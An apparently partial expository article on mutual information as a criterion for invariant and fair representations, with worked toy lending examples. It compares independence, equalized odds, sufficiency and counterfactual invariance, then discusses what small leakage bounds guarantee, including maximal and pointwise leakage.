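# Mutual information as a criterion for invariant representations

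## Background: representations, attributes to be removed, and mutual information

A neural network that reads a loan application or a chest X-ray first turns it into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its later steps use those numbers instead of the original. Researchers call a representation invariant to an attribute, such as a person's sex or the hospital that took a scan, when it does not vary with that attribute. This usually means that the two are statistically independent, so someone who sees the representation learns nothing about the attribute. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much can be learned about one from the other, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. People who build invariant representations therefore often state their aim as reducing this mutual information to zero, or near it, while keeping the representation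 useful.

Suppose a lender wants to score applicants without using their sex. The input X is the application form, with income, job, postcode and any other data the lender holds. Sex is the sensitive attribute S, and whether the applicant would repay is the target Y. An encoder turns X into a representation Z, and the scoring model, which may belong to another firm, gets only Z. The encoder is deterministic if the same form always yields the same Z, and stochastic if it adds randomness. The lender wants Z to contain little information about S, called leakage, and to retain a lot of information about Y, or about X in general if the lender does not yet know what else it will want to predict.

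### Where the wish came from

Older methods for removing unwanted information from data were developed for purposes other than fairness. Observational studies cannot control every factor, so analysts have long "regressed out" unwanted ones afterwards. For example, they estimate the effect of age on a measurement and subtract it. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) trace this history in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* and note a practical drawback, that later analyses need to have observed the same unwanted factors. In computer vision, the unwanted factor was usually the viewpoint. Steerable filters, and later SIFT (the scale-invariant feature transform), were hand-designed methods for describing images that could cope with rotation or a change of scale, so that a mug would get much the same description from near and from far.

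Another motive for removing S was transfer between data sources, known as domain adaptation. Suppose a team has labelled scans from one hospital and wants a model that works in a second. S is then the identity of the hospital, and the hope is that a predictor built on a Z that contains no information about S will work in both. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, list domain adaptation alongside privacy, where S is hidden so that nobody who receives Z can infer it.

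Work on fairness came later and supplied much of the subject's vocabulary. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the idea of a fair representation, with bank loans among its motivating cases. Zemel and colleagues adopted an arrangement that Dwork and colleagues had proposed in 2011, in which an impartial party converts data about people into representations and a vendor who wants to classify those people gets only the representations. The earlier scheme needed a ready-made measure of how similar any two people are, and it had no procedure for people outside the original data. Zemel and colleagues made finding the representation a learning problem with two competing goals, to remove whatever identifies a person as a member of the protected group "while retaining as much other information as possible". They also noted the resemblance to the information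 bottleneck, an older problem of compressing data while keeping its information about a relevant variable.

The aim has changed little since. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) still describes the field as a search for useful encodings "whose distributions are insensitive to protected attributes". But the starting point is different. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) starts from representations that a large model has already produced, including GPT-4's, and studies how to erase a concept such as gender from them, for instance before a company uses them to screen résumés. The company did not control what those representations encode. Because the party doing the erasing may not know the eventual task, the goal is to preserve information about X as a whole, whereas most earlier work on invariance preserved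 information about one chosen Y.

### What the encoder may see

Most of this work assumes that the encoder computes Z from X and, if it is stochastic, from random numbers unrelated to S. The variables then form a chain, S → X → Z, which means that once X is known, Z adds no information about S, because any trace of S in Z came through X. The arrows do not imply causation. The same holds for Y.

Moyer and colleagues give practical reasons for building encoders this way. Their encoder needs S during training but not afterwards, which matters when S is expensive to collect or legally unwise to share. *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025) assumes even less access: the agent who works with X cannot directly observe either the sensitive attribute or the target. The chain still allows an encoder to take S as input if S is part of X, as it is when the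 form has a box for sex.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable. If A takes the value a with probability p(a), its entropy is

H(A) = Σ p(a) log₂ (1/p(a)),

and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 30% of the time has 0.3 × 1.7370 + 0.7 × 0.5146 = 0.881 bits, slightly less, since one can guess it slightly better. A coin with two heads has none. Entropy is also, roughly, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes on average to find out the value of A: the best line of questioning needs at least H(A) and never as much as one question more.

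Conditional entropy, H(A|B), is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, after one learns B. Mutual information is the drop from the one to the other:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B) = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [ p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b)) ].

It is the average number of bits that knowing one variable tells about the other. The second form shows that it is symmetric in A and B. It also compares the actual joint probabilities with the ones that independent variables would have; if A and B are independent, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the sum vanishes. The converse holds too, and the sum is never negative, so zero mutual information and independence are the same condition. (For continuous variables an integral replaces the sum.)

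A toy version of the lender is small enough to compute by hand. Half the applicants have S = 0 and half have S = 1. Of the first group 30% would repay (Y = 1), and of the second 70%. The form X reveals both S and Y, and in the barest case it consists of those two entries and nothing else. The four possible forms then have these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 (would default) | Y = 1 (would repay) |
|---|---|---|
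| S = 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| S = 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Half of all applicants would repay, so H(Y) = 1 bit. Once one knows S, the repayment rate is 30% or 70%, and the uncertainty is 0.881 bits either way. So I(S;Y) = 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits. The second formula gives the same answer straight from the table: 0.7 × log₂(0.35/0.25) + 0.3 × log₂(0.15/0.25) = 0.340 − 0.221 = 0.119. The form as a whole has an entropy of 1.881 bits. (Someone who asks first about one of the two common forms, then about the other, and then splits the rare pair needs 1.95 questions on average.)

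No one can tell for certain from a real form whether the applicant will repay. But in their analysis of classification, Zhao and colleagues also assume that X determines both Y and S. They have a good reason, since any shortfall in Z must then come from the representation rather than from a poor input. They add that dropping the assumption complicates the analysis without fundamentally changing the conclusions.

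### Why deleting the column is not enough

Deleting the S column does not fully hide sex. In the toy form, it leaves Z = Y, and Y still carries 0.119 bits of information about S. Someone who sees only Y and guesses S = 1 for every repayer and S = 0 for everyone else is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess.

Real forms have many more columns that can reveal a person's sex. Zemel and colleagues said that blinding a decision-maker to an attribute is hard because many of the remaining attributes may correlate with it. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018), a report on a workshop of about fifty experts, likewise presents fair representations as a remedy for data in which other features reveal group membership.

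Images have no column to delete. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, report how well classifiers could tell patient groups apart from medical images alone, for eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On two collections of chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.980 and 0.986 for sex, and 0.936 and 0.951 for race (white or non-white). A patient's sex is therefore almost perfectly predictable from an X-ray even without the patient record. On photographs of the back of the eye, the AUC for sex was only 0.642. In the limiting case, where the image does not shift the odds of group membership from the base rates, I(X;S) is zero and there is nothing to remove.

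### Conditional mutual information and the chain rule

Leakage can also sit in combinations of columns, and describing that takes one more quantity. Conditional mutual information,

I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C),

is the information that A and B share once one knows C. One might expect it to be smaller than I(A;B), since C may already account for some of what the two have in common. In the toy example this is what happens: I(S;Y) is 0.119 bits, but I(S;Y|X) is 0, because X settles both S and Y and leaves nothing for either to tell about the other.

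Conditional mutual information can also be larger than unconditional mutual information. Suppose a clerk flips a fair coin for each applicant, writes the result (0 or 1) in a column N, and writes in a second column W whether N equals S. N is independent of S, and so is W, because the coin matches S half the time whatever S is. So I(N;S) = 0 and I(W;S) = 0. But the two columns together determine S exactly, so I(W;S|N) is a full bit, and a lender who audited the form one column at a time would miss it.

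The chain rule does the bookkeeping for such cases:

I(B,C;A) = I(C;A) + I(B;A|C).

The information a pair of variables carries about A equals the information the first carries about A plus what the second adds once the first is known. For the clerk's columns, the sum is 0 + 1 = 1 bit. The toy form also carries 1 bit about S in total, with 0.119 bits coming through Y and 0.881 bits that only the S column adds. Deleting the S column removes the 0.881 bits and leaves the 0.119.

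### The data processing inequality

The chain S → X → Z amounts to the statement that I(Z;S|X) = 0. Moyer and colleagues spell out why: the distribution of Z depends only on X, so for someone who knows X, learning S as well does nothing to reduce the uncertainty about Z. Applying the chain rule to the pair (X, Z) in both orders gives

I(X,Z;S) = I(X;S) + I(Z;S|X) = I(X;S),

I(X,Z;S) = I(Z;S) + I(X;S|Z) ≥ I(Z;S),

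and therefore I(Z;S) ≤ I(X;S). This is the data processing inequality. No processing of X, deterministic or random, can produce information about S that X did not already hold. The same argument with Y in place of S gives I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), so an encoder cannot create information about the target either. In the toy example both ceilings are 1 bit.

The inequality applies again at every later step. Suppose the lender deletes the S column, then flips each Y entry with probability 0.1 before passing the column to a vendor as Z. Then Z = 1 for 66% of the group with S = 1 and 34% of the other group, and the leakage falls from 0.119 to 0.075 bits. No score the vendor computes from Z alone can carry more than 0.075 bits about sex, however much computing power the vendor uses.

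This is why the division of labour in Zemel and colleagues' scheme can work. The impartial party limits the leakage of Z once, and the limit then covers every model that a vendor builds on Z alone. The limit may fail if the vendor combines Z with other data. If the lender passes on only the clerk's column W, the leakage is exactly zero, but a vendor who already has column N can combine the two columns to recover every applicant's sex.

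## What "invariant" can mean: independence and four other definitions

Researchers who call a representation invariant usually mean that it is independent of S. But four other conditions are also called invariance or serve a similar purpose, and an encoder can satisfy one of them while badly failing another. In the definitions below, g is the encoder, so Z = g(X), and r is everything in the input except the entry for S. X(s) is the input a person would have had if their S had been s.

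1. Independence: I(Z;S) = 0.
2. Functional invariance: g(s, r) = g(s′, r) for every s, s′ and r. Changing the S entry and leaving the rest of the form alone never changes Z.
3. Equalized odds, also called separation: I(Z;S|Y) = 0. Among people with the same Y, Z is independent of S.
4. Sufficiency: I(Y;S|Z) = 0. Among people with the same Z, Y is independent of S.
5. Counterfactual invariance: g(X(s)) = g(X(s′)) with probability 1, for every s and s′. A person's Z would have been the same whatever their S.

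(If the encoder adds randomness, functional and counterfactual invariance compare two outputs that use the same random numbers.)

### Independence and functional invariance

These two definitions sound alike, but neither implies the other. Let the form consist of S and the clerk's coin flip N, and let the encoder output Z = S XOR N, which is 0 when the two entries agree and 1 when they differ. This is the clerk's column W with 0 and 1 swapped, so I(Z;S) = 0 and Z is independent of S. But changing only the S entry on any form always changes Z.

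A postcode can cause the opposite failure. Suppose S is ethnic group and a town has two equally large groups and two postcodes, with 80% of one group living in the first postcode and 80% of the other in the second. The encoder drops the S entry and passes on the postcode. Changing the entry has no effect on Z, so functional invariance holds. Yet anyone who sees Z can guess a person's group with 80% accuracy, and the leakage is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

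The Stanford MSE 125 course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* uses the same case, with race and ZIP code. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call the hope that deleting the column will be enough "fairness through unawareness".

Functional invariance guarantees that two applicants whose forms differ only in the S box get the same Z, and so the same decision. It is also the natural requirement in computer vision, where Zhao and colleagues describe representations that should ignore rotation, translation and scale. Engineers often encourage it by training on altered copies of each image. But even in vision, functional invariance does not imply independence. If every mug in a collection stands upright and every bowl lies tilted, a Z that distinguishes mugs from bowls will predict the object's angle, even if rotating an object has no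 effect on the encoder's output.

Independence guarantees that any decision made from Z alone has the same rate in every group, whatever the vendor is trying to predict. *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* notes that the privacy literature calls independence "perfect privacy". Moyer and colleagues define invariance as independence and follow earlier work in calling such encodings fair, but they say in a footnote that they have no opinion on whether the encodings are fair in any general or legal sense.

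The guarantee also requires Z as a whole to be independent of S, which does not follow from the independence of its parts. The clerk's two columns are each independent of S but together reveal it. The same can happen in a larger representation. Suppose 511 entries are fair coin flips and the last entry is the XOR of S with all of them. Any 511 of the 512 entries are then independent of S, but the full set determines it. An audit that tests entries one at a time, or even in subsets of up to 511, can therefore find no dependence on S in a representation that fully reveals it.

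### Equalized odds and sufficiency

Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds, which requires a prediction to be independent of S given Y. For a yes-or-no decision, the two groups must have the same true positive rate (the share of repayers who get the loan) and the same false positive rate (the share of defaulters who get it). Their weaker version, equal opportunity, equalises only the true positive rate. If a representation Z is itself independent of S given Y, every classifier that uses only Z satisfies equalized odds. This guarantee covers only the Y used in the definition, so a vendor who predicts something else from Z does not get it.

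Sufficiency reverses the roles of Z and Y. It requires Y to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same Z. For example, if 80% of the men with a certain Z would repay, then 80% of the women with that Z would too. When Z is a single risk score, this is close to calibration within groups.

The toy lender shows that a representation can satisfy both equalized odds and sufficiency without satisfying independence. Repayment rates in the two groups are 30% and 70%. Suppose the encoder outputs Z = Y. Every repayer then has Z = 1 and every defaulter Z = 0, in both groups, so I(Z;S|Y) = 0 and equalized odds holds. Z also determines Y, so S adds no information about Y once Z is known. Hence I(Y;S|Z) = 0 and sufficiency holds. But I(Z;S) = I(Y;S) = 0.119 bits, so independence fails.

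The chain rule, applied to the pair (Z, Y) in both orders, ties the three conditions together:

I(Z;S) + I(Y;S|Z) = I(Y;S) + I(Z;S|Y).

I(Y;S) is a property of the population, so the encoder cannot change it. A representation that satisfies both equalized odds and sufficiency therefore leaks exactly I(Y;S), here 0.119 bits. No encoder can satisfy both independence and sufficiency unless Y and S are independent, because otherwise the left side would be zero and the right side would not.

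When the target is yes-or-no and its rate differs between groups, Z can satisfy both independence and equalized odds only if it carries no information about the target. Suppose a given value of Z has probability a among defaulters and b among repayers. Under equalized odds, a and b are the same in both groups, so the value has probability 0.7a + 0.3b in the group where 70% default and 0.3a + 0.7b in the group where 30% default. Independence requires these to be equal, which happens only if a = b. Since this holds for every value of Z, Z carries no information about repayment.

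The table gives the results for four encoders on a toy form with an added coin flip N that is independent of both S and Y.

| Output | Independence | Functional invariance | Equalized odds | Sufficiency | Counterfactual invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole form | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Y | no | yes | yes | yes | depends on the causal model |
| S XOR N | yes | no | yes | no | no |
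| A constant | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Sufficiency does not limit leakage. As the sufficiency column shows, an encoder that passes on everything, S included, satisfies the condition, while one that passes on nothing fails it, because the two groups still repay at different rates when nothing is known about the applicants. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) cites a 2019 result by Liu and colleagues that ordinary training for accuracy, under certain loss functions, tends to produce sufficiency without a fairness constraint.

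### Why anyone would train for sufficiency

The main case for sufficiency comes from work on transfer between data sources. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts with the example of a network that learns to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them and then fails on cows at the beach. Here S is the environment that a picture comes from. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the link between grass and cows varies with S, which is a sign that it is unreliable. The paper looks for a representation that allows the same classifier to be optimal in every environment. For the usual loss functions, this means that the average of Y given Z = z is the same in every environment where z occurs. When Y is a yes-or-no label, this condition is the same as sufficiency.

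Arjovsky and colleagues argue that independence is the wrong invariance for this purpose. Suppose half the cases are positive where a team trains its classifier and 90% are positive where the team uses it, with no other difference. If Z has the same distribution in both settings, a classifier that labels half the training cases positive will also label half the new cases positive, so it can be right about at most 60% of them. (Arjovsky and colleagues give the maximum as 20%, which looks like a mistake.) A classifier trained on the first data set without an invariance constraint would have transferred well.

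Independence can also be too lax. Arjovsky and colleagues built an artificial test from images of handwritten digits. They labelled each image by whether the digit was 5 or above, flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and coloured the images red or green. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. A model trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and scored 17.1% on the test images. Their method scored 66.9%, and a classifier that used shape perfectly would score 75%. Red and green are about equally common in all three environments, so colour is independent of the environment, and an encoder that kept only colour would satisfy independence. It would fail sufficiency because the relation between colour and label changes across environments. Equalized odds would also have ruled out this encoder, as Arjovsky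 and colleagues acknowledge, but only because the mix of digits stayed the same across environments.

In the dialogue between two students that closes their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest treating social groups as environments. An invariant predictor is then one for which the best way to treat people with similar relevant features is the same in every group. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* shows that when Z is a single number, the practical version of Arjovsky and colleagues' training penalty reduces the measure of insufficiency used in fairness research. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) treats their condition as sufficiency extended from a score to a whole representation, and concludes that methods built for changing environments can also be used for fairness.

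### Counterfactual invariance

Functional invariance concerns an edit to the form, whereas counterfactual invariance concerns a change to the world before anyone fills in the form. In the segregated town, a person born into the other group might well have grown up in the other postcode. In that case, the postcode is functionally but not counterfactually invariant.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) proposed the condition in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* to make sense of stress tests on text models, such as changing "Mexican" to "Indian" in a restaurant review and checking that the predicted sentiment does not change. Nobody can observe the same person under two values of S, so deciding whether a representation meets the condition requires a causal model. In the toy lender example, Z = Y is counterfactually invariant if sex has no influence on repayment and the gap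 comes from, say, how the lender recruited its customers. Each customer's Y would then have been the same had their sex been different, even though Z carries 0.119 bits of information about sex. If sex does affect repayment, perhaps through pay, Z is not invariant.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show how little one can learn from the data in such a case. Suppose S can influence a yes-or-no outcome and nothing else links the two. Each person is one of four types: the outcome is always no, always yes, equal to S, or the opposite of S. The data determine only the rate of yes in each group, and many mixtures of the four types produce the same pair of rates. With rates of 30% and 70%, Fawkes and Evans's formula allows the share of people whose outcome does not depend on S to be anything from 0 to 60%. With rates of 50% and 50%, it can be anything from 0 to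 100%. S XOR N and a coin flip unaffected by S produce identical data, but the share is 0% for S XOR N, because changing S changes everyone's outcome, and 100% for the coin flip.

Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a change in S would change the outcome. They also show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant functions are those of variables that S does not causally affect. If S affects everything on the form, as many people argue race and sex do, only constant functions are counterfactually invariant.

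In the other direction, counterfactual invariance does imply a form of independence, and Veitch and colleagues show that the form depends on what causes what. Their first example is a model that predicts how many readers will vote a product review helpful, where S is the review's sentiment and the text causes the votes. If S and the votes are linked only through the text and through common causes, such as the type of product, a counterfactually invariant predictor must be independent of S. Their second example is a model that infers a film's star rating from a review, where S is the genre and the reviewer's opinion causes the text. In this case, a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy equalized odds. The training penalty should therefore fit the causal structure, since the wrong penalty may not help or may discard more information than necessary.

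They also prove that, under similar conditions, the best counterfactually invariant predictor on the training data remains the best such predictor when the non-causal link between Y and S changes, as long as the overall distribution of Y stays the same.

### When groups differ in the target

The longest-running dispute is over whether independence is the right requirement when Y and S are related. Hardt and colleagues take up objections that Dwork and colleagues raised earlier and argue that it is not, for two reasons.

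One problem is that independence permits plainly unfair treatment. At the toy lender, let Z = 1 for exactly the 30% of the S = 0 group who would repay, and for a random 30% of the S = 1 group. Z is then independent of S, but a vendor who lends whenever Z = 1 accepts every repayer in the first group and only 30% of the repayers in the second, along with 30% of its defaulters. This can happen unintentionally, simply because the lender has little training data about one group.

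The other reason is that independence rules out Z = Y. Hardt and colleagues think a perfect predictor can hardly count as discriminatory when it matches what actually happens. Forbidding it can also greatly reduce accuracy. Equalized odds always allows a perfect predictor. Xu (2026) makes much the same case in terms of information in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*. If I(Z;S|Y) measures how far a prediction violates equalized odds, the prediction may depend on S only through the information S and Y share, which suits populations whose base rates differ.

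This argument does not apply to privacy, because a representation that satisfies equalized odds can still reveal as much about S as Y does. At the toy lender, that is enough to guess a person's sex correctly 70% of the time. To address this, *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* also limits how far seeing Z may shift the odds of S.

Even within fairness, the argument depends on how accurate the labels are. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) distinguishes the recorded outcome from the true one, using reoffending as an example. If the police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, rearrest records will show a difference between groups that may not exist in their behaviour, and a model trained on those records will probably learn to discriminate. The paper describes two possible assumptions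 from earlier work. Under "We're All Equal", the true outcome is independent of S. Under "What You See Is What You Get", the recorded outcome is the true one.

The toy numbers fit either assumption. Suppose that 70% of both groups would really repay, but the lender's records wrongly list four in seven of the S = 0 repayers as defaulters, perhaps because one branch logs late payments as defaults. The recorded repayment rates are then 30% for S = 0 and 70% for S = 1, as before. An encoder that outputs the recorded Y satisfies equalized odds against the records, but a lender using it would reject 57% of the S = 0 applicants who would repay and none of the S = 1 applicants who would. An encoder that outputs the true outcome is independent of S, but it violates equalized odds against the records, because Z = 1 for 57% of the recorded defaulters with S = 0 and for none of those with S = 1.

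*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) concludes that the choice of method has to follow from an explicit choice of worldview. If structural bias has distorted the data, only methods that equalise groups prevent discrimination, but if the data are accurate, those methods are unfair to individuals. Equalized odds is harder to place. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) treats equal false positive rates as a measure for people who suspect structural bias, and equal calibration as one for people who think the differences between groups are benign, for example a result of personal choices. On that reading, equalized odds and sufficiency belong to different worldviews, and Hardt and colleagues are closer to the defenders of independence than their argument suggests.

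The reply from biased labels is a good one, but it doesn't show that independence is enough to correct the labels. If the true outcome is independent of S, then a perfect representation of it will be too. The encoder that picks a random 30% of one group also produces an output independent of S, but it doesn't correct any labels.

The data can't show which assumption is right either, because the records lack the true outcome. Jones and Glocker make this point about medical images, where a disease may appear more often in one group because unequal access to care has made it more common there, or because software that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports works worse in one language than in another. They argue that every method for reducing bias, and every metric for measuring it, relies on such causal assumptions, including ethical ones about which influences of S a model should keep. Requiring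 independence assumes that the training data contain a bias that will be absent where the model is used.

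## Why zero mutual information is the target, and what a small value guarantees

A lender that wants Z to be independent of S still needs a number to train against, since a real encoder will usually fall short of exact independence. Four claims support using mutual information: it is zero only under independence, no later computation can increase it, it picks up every form of dependence, and a small value limits what a recipient can do. The first three hold without qualification. The fourth also holds, but the guarantee is weaker than one might expect, and most of the objections concern it.

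### Zero leakage means independence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂ (p/q), measures how far a distribution p differs from a distribution q. Mutual information is the divergence of the joint distribution p(z,s) from the product p(z) p(s). When z and s are independent, these two distributions are identical, so the mutual information is zero. We still need to show that it is never negative and that it is zero only when z and s are independent.

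The proof needs one fact about logarithms: ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Set t = p(z) p(s) / p(z,s) and sum over all pairs (z, s) that can occur:

−I(Z;S) × ln 2 = Σ p(z,s) ln t ≤ Σ p(z,s) (t − 1) = Σ p(z) p(s) − 1 ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the products p(z) p(s) sum to 1 over all pairs, and so to at most 1 over the pairs that can occur. Leakage is therefore never negative. If it is zero, both inequalities are equalities. Equality in the first gives t = 1, so p(z,s) = p(z) p(s) for every pair that can occur. Equality in the second means the products sum to 1 over those pairs, so p(z) p(s) is zero for every other pair, as is p(z,s). The two distributions agree everywhere, so z and s are independent.

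*InfoCensor* (Zheng and Li, 2022) applies the same argument to decisions. It writes the mutual information between a decision and S as the average, over groups, of the divergence between the group's decisions and the whole population's. Divergence is never negative, so the average is zero only if every group has the same decision rates as the population, which is called statistical parity.

S can also be a list of attributes. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) chose mutual information in *MIFair* partly for this reason. They trained classifiers on census records with race, sex and relationship status as three yes-or-no attributes, which make eight groups. Comparing the groups two at a time would take 28 comparisons, whereas the mutual information with the whole list is a single number that is zero only if all eight groups are treated alike.

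The second claim follows from the data processing inequality. If I(Z;S) = 0, no score or guess computed from Z alone can contain information about S. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) argues that this rules out parity in bad faith, such as picking the qualified people from one group and random people from the other, since nobody can tell from Z who belongs to which group. This holds for the vendor, who sees only Z, but not for the encoder, which sees X. The encoder that passes on every repayer from one group and a random 30% of the other selects people in this bad-faith way, and its output has zero leakage.

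Zero leakage also doesn't make a representation useful, because a constant representation has zero leakage too. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) still strictly requires I(Z;S) = 0, so it has to examine separately when a representation that meets this requirement can carry any information about the target.

### What correlation misses

Correlation is a more familiar measure of dependence, and it is easier to compute, but it detects only straight-line relationships. Let Z be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let S = 1 exactly when Z = 0. One of the two variables is always 0, so their product is too, and Z averages 0. The covariance is therefore 0 − 0 × 1/3 = 0, and so is the correlation. But Z determines S, so

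I(Z;S) = H(S) = (1/3) log₂ 3 + (2/3) log₂ 1.5 = 0.918 bits,

which is all the information about S there is. A predictor that applies a single cut-off to Z is right at most two times in three, no better than answering S = 0 every time. A predictor that takes the absolute value of Z first is always right.

Correlation also depends on the labels. If the encoder outputs 0, 2 and 1 in place of −1, 0 and 1, the correlation rises from 0 to 0.87, although a recipient can learn exactly as much as before. Mutual information stays at 0.918 bits because it depends only on the probabilities. This matters for neural networks because later layers can relabel and recombine the entries of Z arbitrarily.

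### What a small value permits

Z often cannot be both useful and independent, so researchers commonly allow leakage of up to some ε. *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* (Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund, 2025) describes how earlier work moved from perfect to bounded parity. The lender then needs to know how much harm ε bits of leakage can do.

One measure of harm is the statistical parity gap, the difference between two groups in the rate of positive decisions. Data processing alone doesn't limit it. As Gupta and colleagues point out, the inequality says only that a decision carries no more information about S than Z does, and information is not a difference in rates. Their Theorem 2 makes the connection. For a yes-or-no S with P(S=1) = π, every decision rule that uses only Z satisfies

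I(Z;S) ≥ g(π, gap),

where g is non-negative, convex and strictly increasing in the gap. A cap on leakage is therefore a cap on the gap of every vendor, including vendors the lender has never heard of.

The proof has two steps. First, a vendor's gap can't exceed the distance between the two groups' distributions of Z, because the vendor sees only Z. Second, leakage is a weighted average of the divergences of those two distributions from the overall distribution of Z, and a known inequality bounds this average from below in terms of the same distance.

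The theorem by Gupta and colleagues gives a looser bound than necessary. It measures the distance between the two groups' distributions as Σ |p(z|S=1) − p(z|S=0)|, but the gap between their rates of yes decisions can't exceed half that sum. Both distributions sum to 1, so the values of z that are more common in one group account for half the sum, and the values that are more common in the other group account for the other half. A vendor creates the largest gap by saying yes only to the values in one of these halves. With two groups of equal size and 0.01 bits of leakage, the theorem allows a gap of about 24 percentage points, and halving the distance reduces this to 12.

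For equal groups there is a short derivation of the exact limit. Let D be a vendor's yes-or-no decision, with the higher rate of yes in the group with S = 1. Treat D as a guess at S, with yes meaning S = 1. The guess is right with probability

½ P(yes|S=1) + ½ P(no|S=0) = (1 + gap)/2.

Write h(p) for the binary entropy, the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For someone who knows D, learning S is the same as learning whether the guess was right. The remaining uncertainty about S is therefore at most the uncertainty about whether the guess was right, H(S|D) ≤ h((1 + gap)/2). Since H(S) = 1 bit,

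I(Z;S) ≥ I(D;S) = 1 − H(S|D) ≥ 1 − h((1 + gap)/2).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 gives (1 + gap)/2 = 0.559, so 0.01 bits still allows a gap of about 12 points and a predictor of S that is right about 56% of the time. This limit is attainable. If Z is S with 44.1% of its entries flipped at random, a vendor who approves whenever Z = 1 accepts 56% of one group and 44% of the other.

| Leakage (bits) | Largest possible gap | Best possible accuracy in guessing S |
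|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.2 points | 50.6% |
| 0.001 | 3.7 points | 51.9% |
| 0.01 | 11.8 points | 55.9% |
| 0.1 | 36.8 points | 68.4% |
| 0.119 (the toy form without its S column) | 40 points | 70% |

When the leakage is small, the largest possible gap is about 1.18 times its square root, so halving the gap means cutting the leakage to a quarter. A lender that wants to guarantee a gap of at most 1 percentage point needs leakage below 0.00007 bits, so leakage that looks negligible next to the 1 bit in S may still allow a larger gap.

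Zheng and Li bound the accuracy of an adversary directly. For a balanced yes-or-no attribute, they prove that no adversary can guess S from Z with a probability above

½ (1 + √(1 − (1 − I(Z;S))²)),

which is 57% at 0.01 bits, close to the exact 56%. Their bound for an attribute with k equally likely values, (I(Z;S) + 1) / log₂ k, is much looser. In one of their experiments S is which of 22 Twitter users wrote a message. With no leakage at all the bound still allows an accuracy of 22%, although the true limit is then one in 22, or 4.5%.

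The guarantee is much weaker when groups differ in size. Suppose one group makes up 1% of applicants, and a vendor rejects everyone in it but approves half of everybody else. The gap in approval rates is 50 percentage points, but the mutual information between the decision and S is only 0.0099 bits, because leakage is an average over people and the rejected group is only 1% of them. To address this, Zheng and Li proposed computing the measure as if all groups were equally large, which gives 0.31 bits for the same decisions. Alternatively, a lender can keep the ordinary measure and set a much stricter ε, since Gupta and colleagues' function g takes the group's share π into account.

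### Leakage concentrated on a few people

A small average leakage can also hide the full exposure of some individuals. Let S be balanced again, and suppose the encoder outputs a person's S with probability 0.01 and a blank otherwise. The leakage is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 bits, the same as for the encoder that flips 44.1% of the entries. With a million customers, this encoder reveals S with certainty for about 10,000 of them.

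*Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) describes a method called "name-and-shame" that stays within a budget of β bits by publishing the whole secret with probability β divided by the secret's entropy, and publishing nothing otherwise. The method works for any secret and any budget, however small.

Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, objected to mutual information as a measure of security because the number of bits leaked should help in calculating the threat, and it may not when an attacker gets only one guess. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, repeat his example, which works for secrets of various lengths. With a random 64-bit secret, one program prints the secret if it is divisible by 8 and prints 1 otherwise, while another always prints the first 9 bits. The first program leaks less information than the second,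 8.17 bits compared with 9, but an attacker who sees its output can guess the entire secret at least one time in eight, compared with one time in 2⁵⁵ for the second.

Issa and colleagues proposed a replacement called maximal leakage. It asks by what factor Z can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing some function of the secret, takes the worst case over all such functions, including random ones, and reports the logarithm:

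log₂ Σ_z max_s p(z|s).

Like mutual information, maximal leakage is zero only under independence, and later processing cannot increase it. It is never smaller than mutual information. It takes the worst case over what the attacker wants to know but still averages over the outputs. Issa and colleagues accept this openly, since their designer tolerates an output that reveals everything if it is rare enough. The encoder that exposes 1% of people scores 0.014 bits on maximal leakage, while the one that spreads its leakage evenly scores 0.16 bits, which is the opposite of the order that anyone worried about exposed individuals would want.

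Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, removed the averaging. They assign a leakage to each output separately,

log₂ max_s p(s|z)/p(s),

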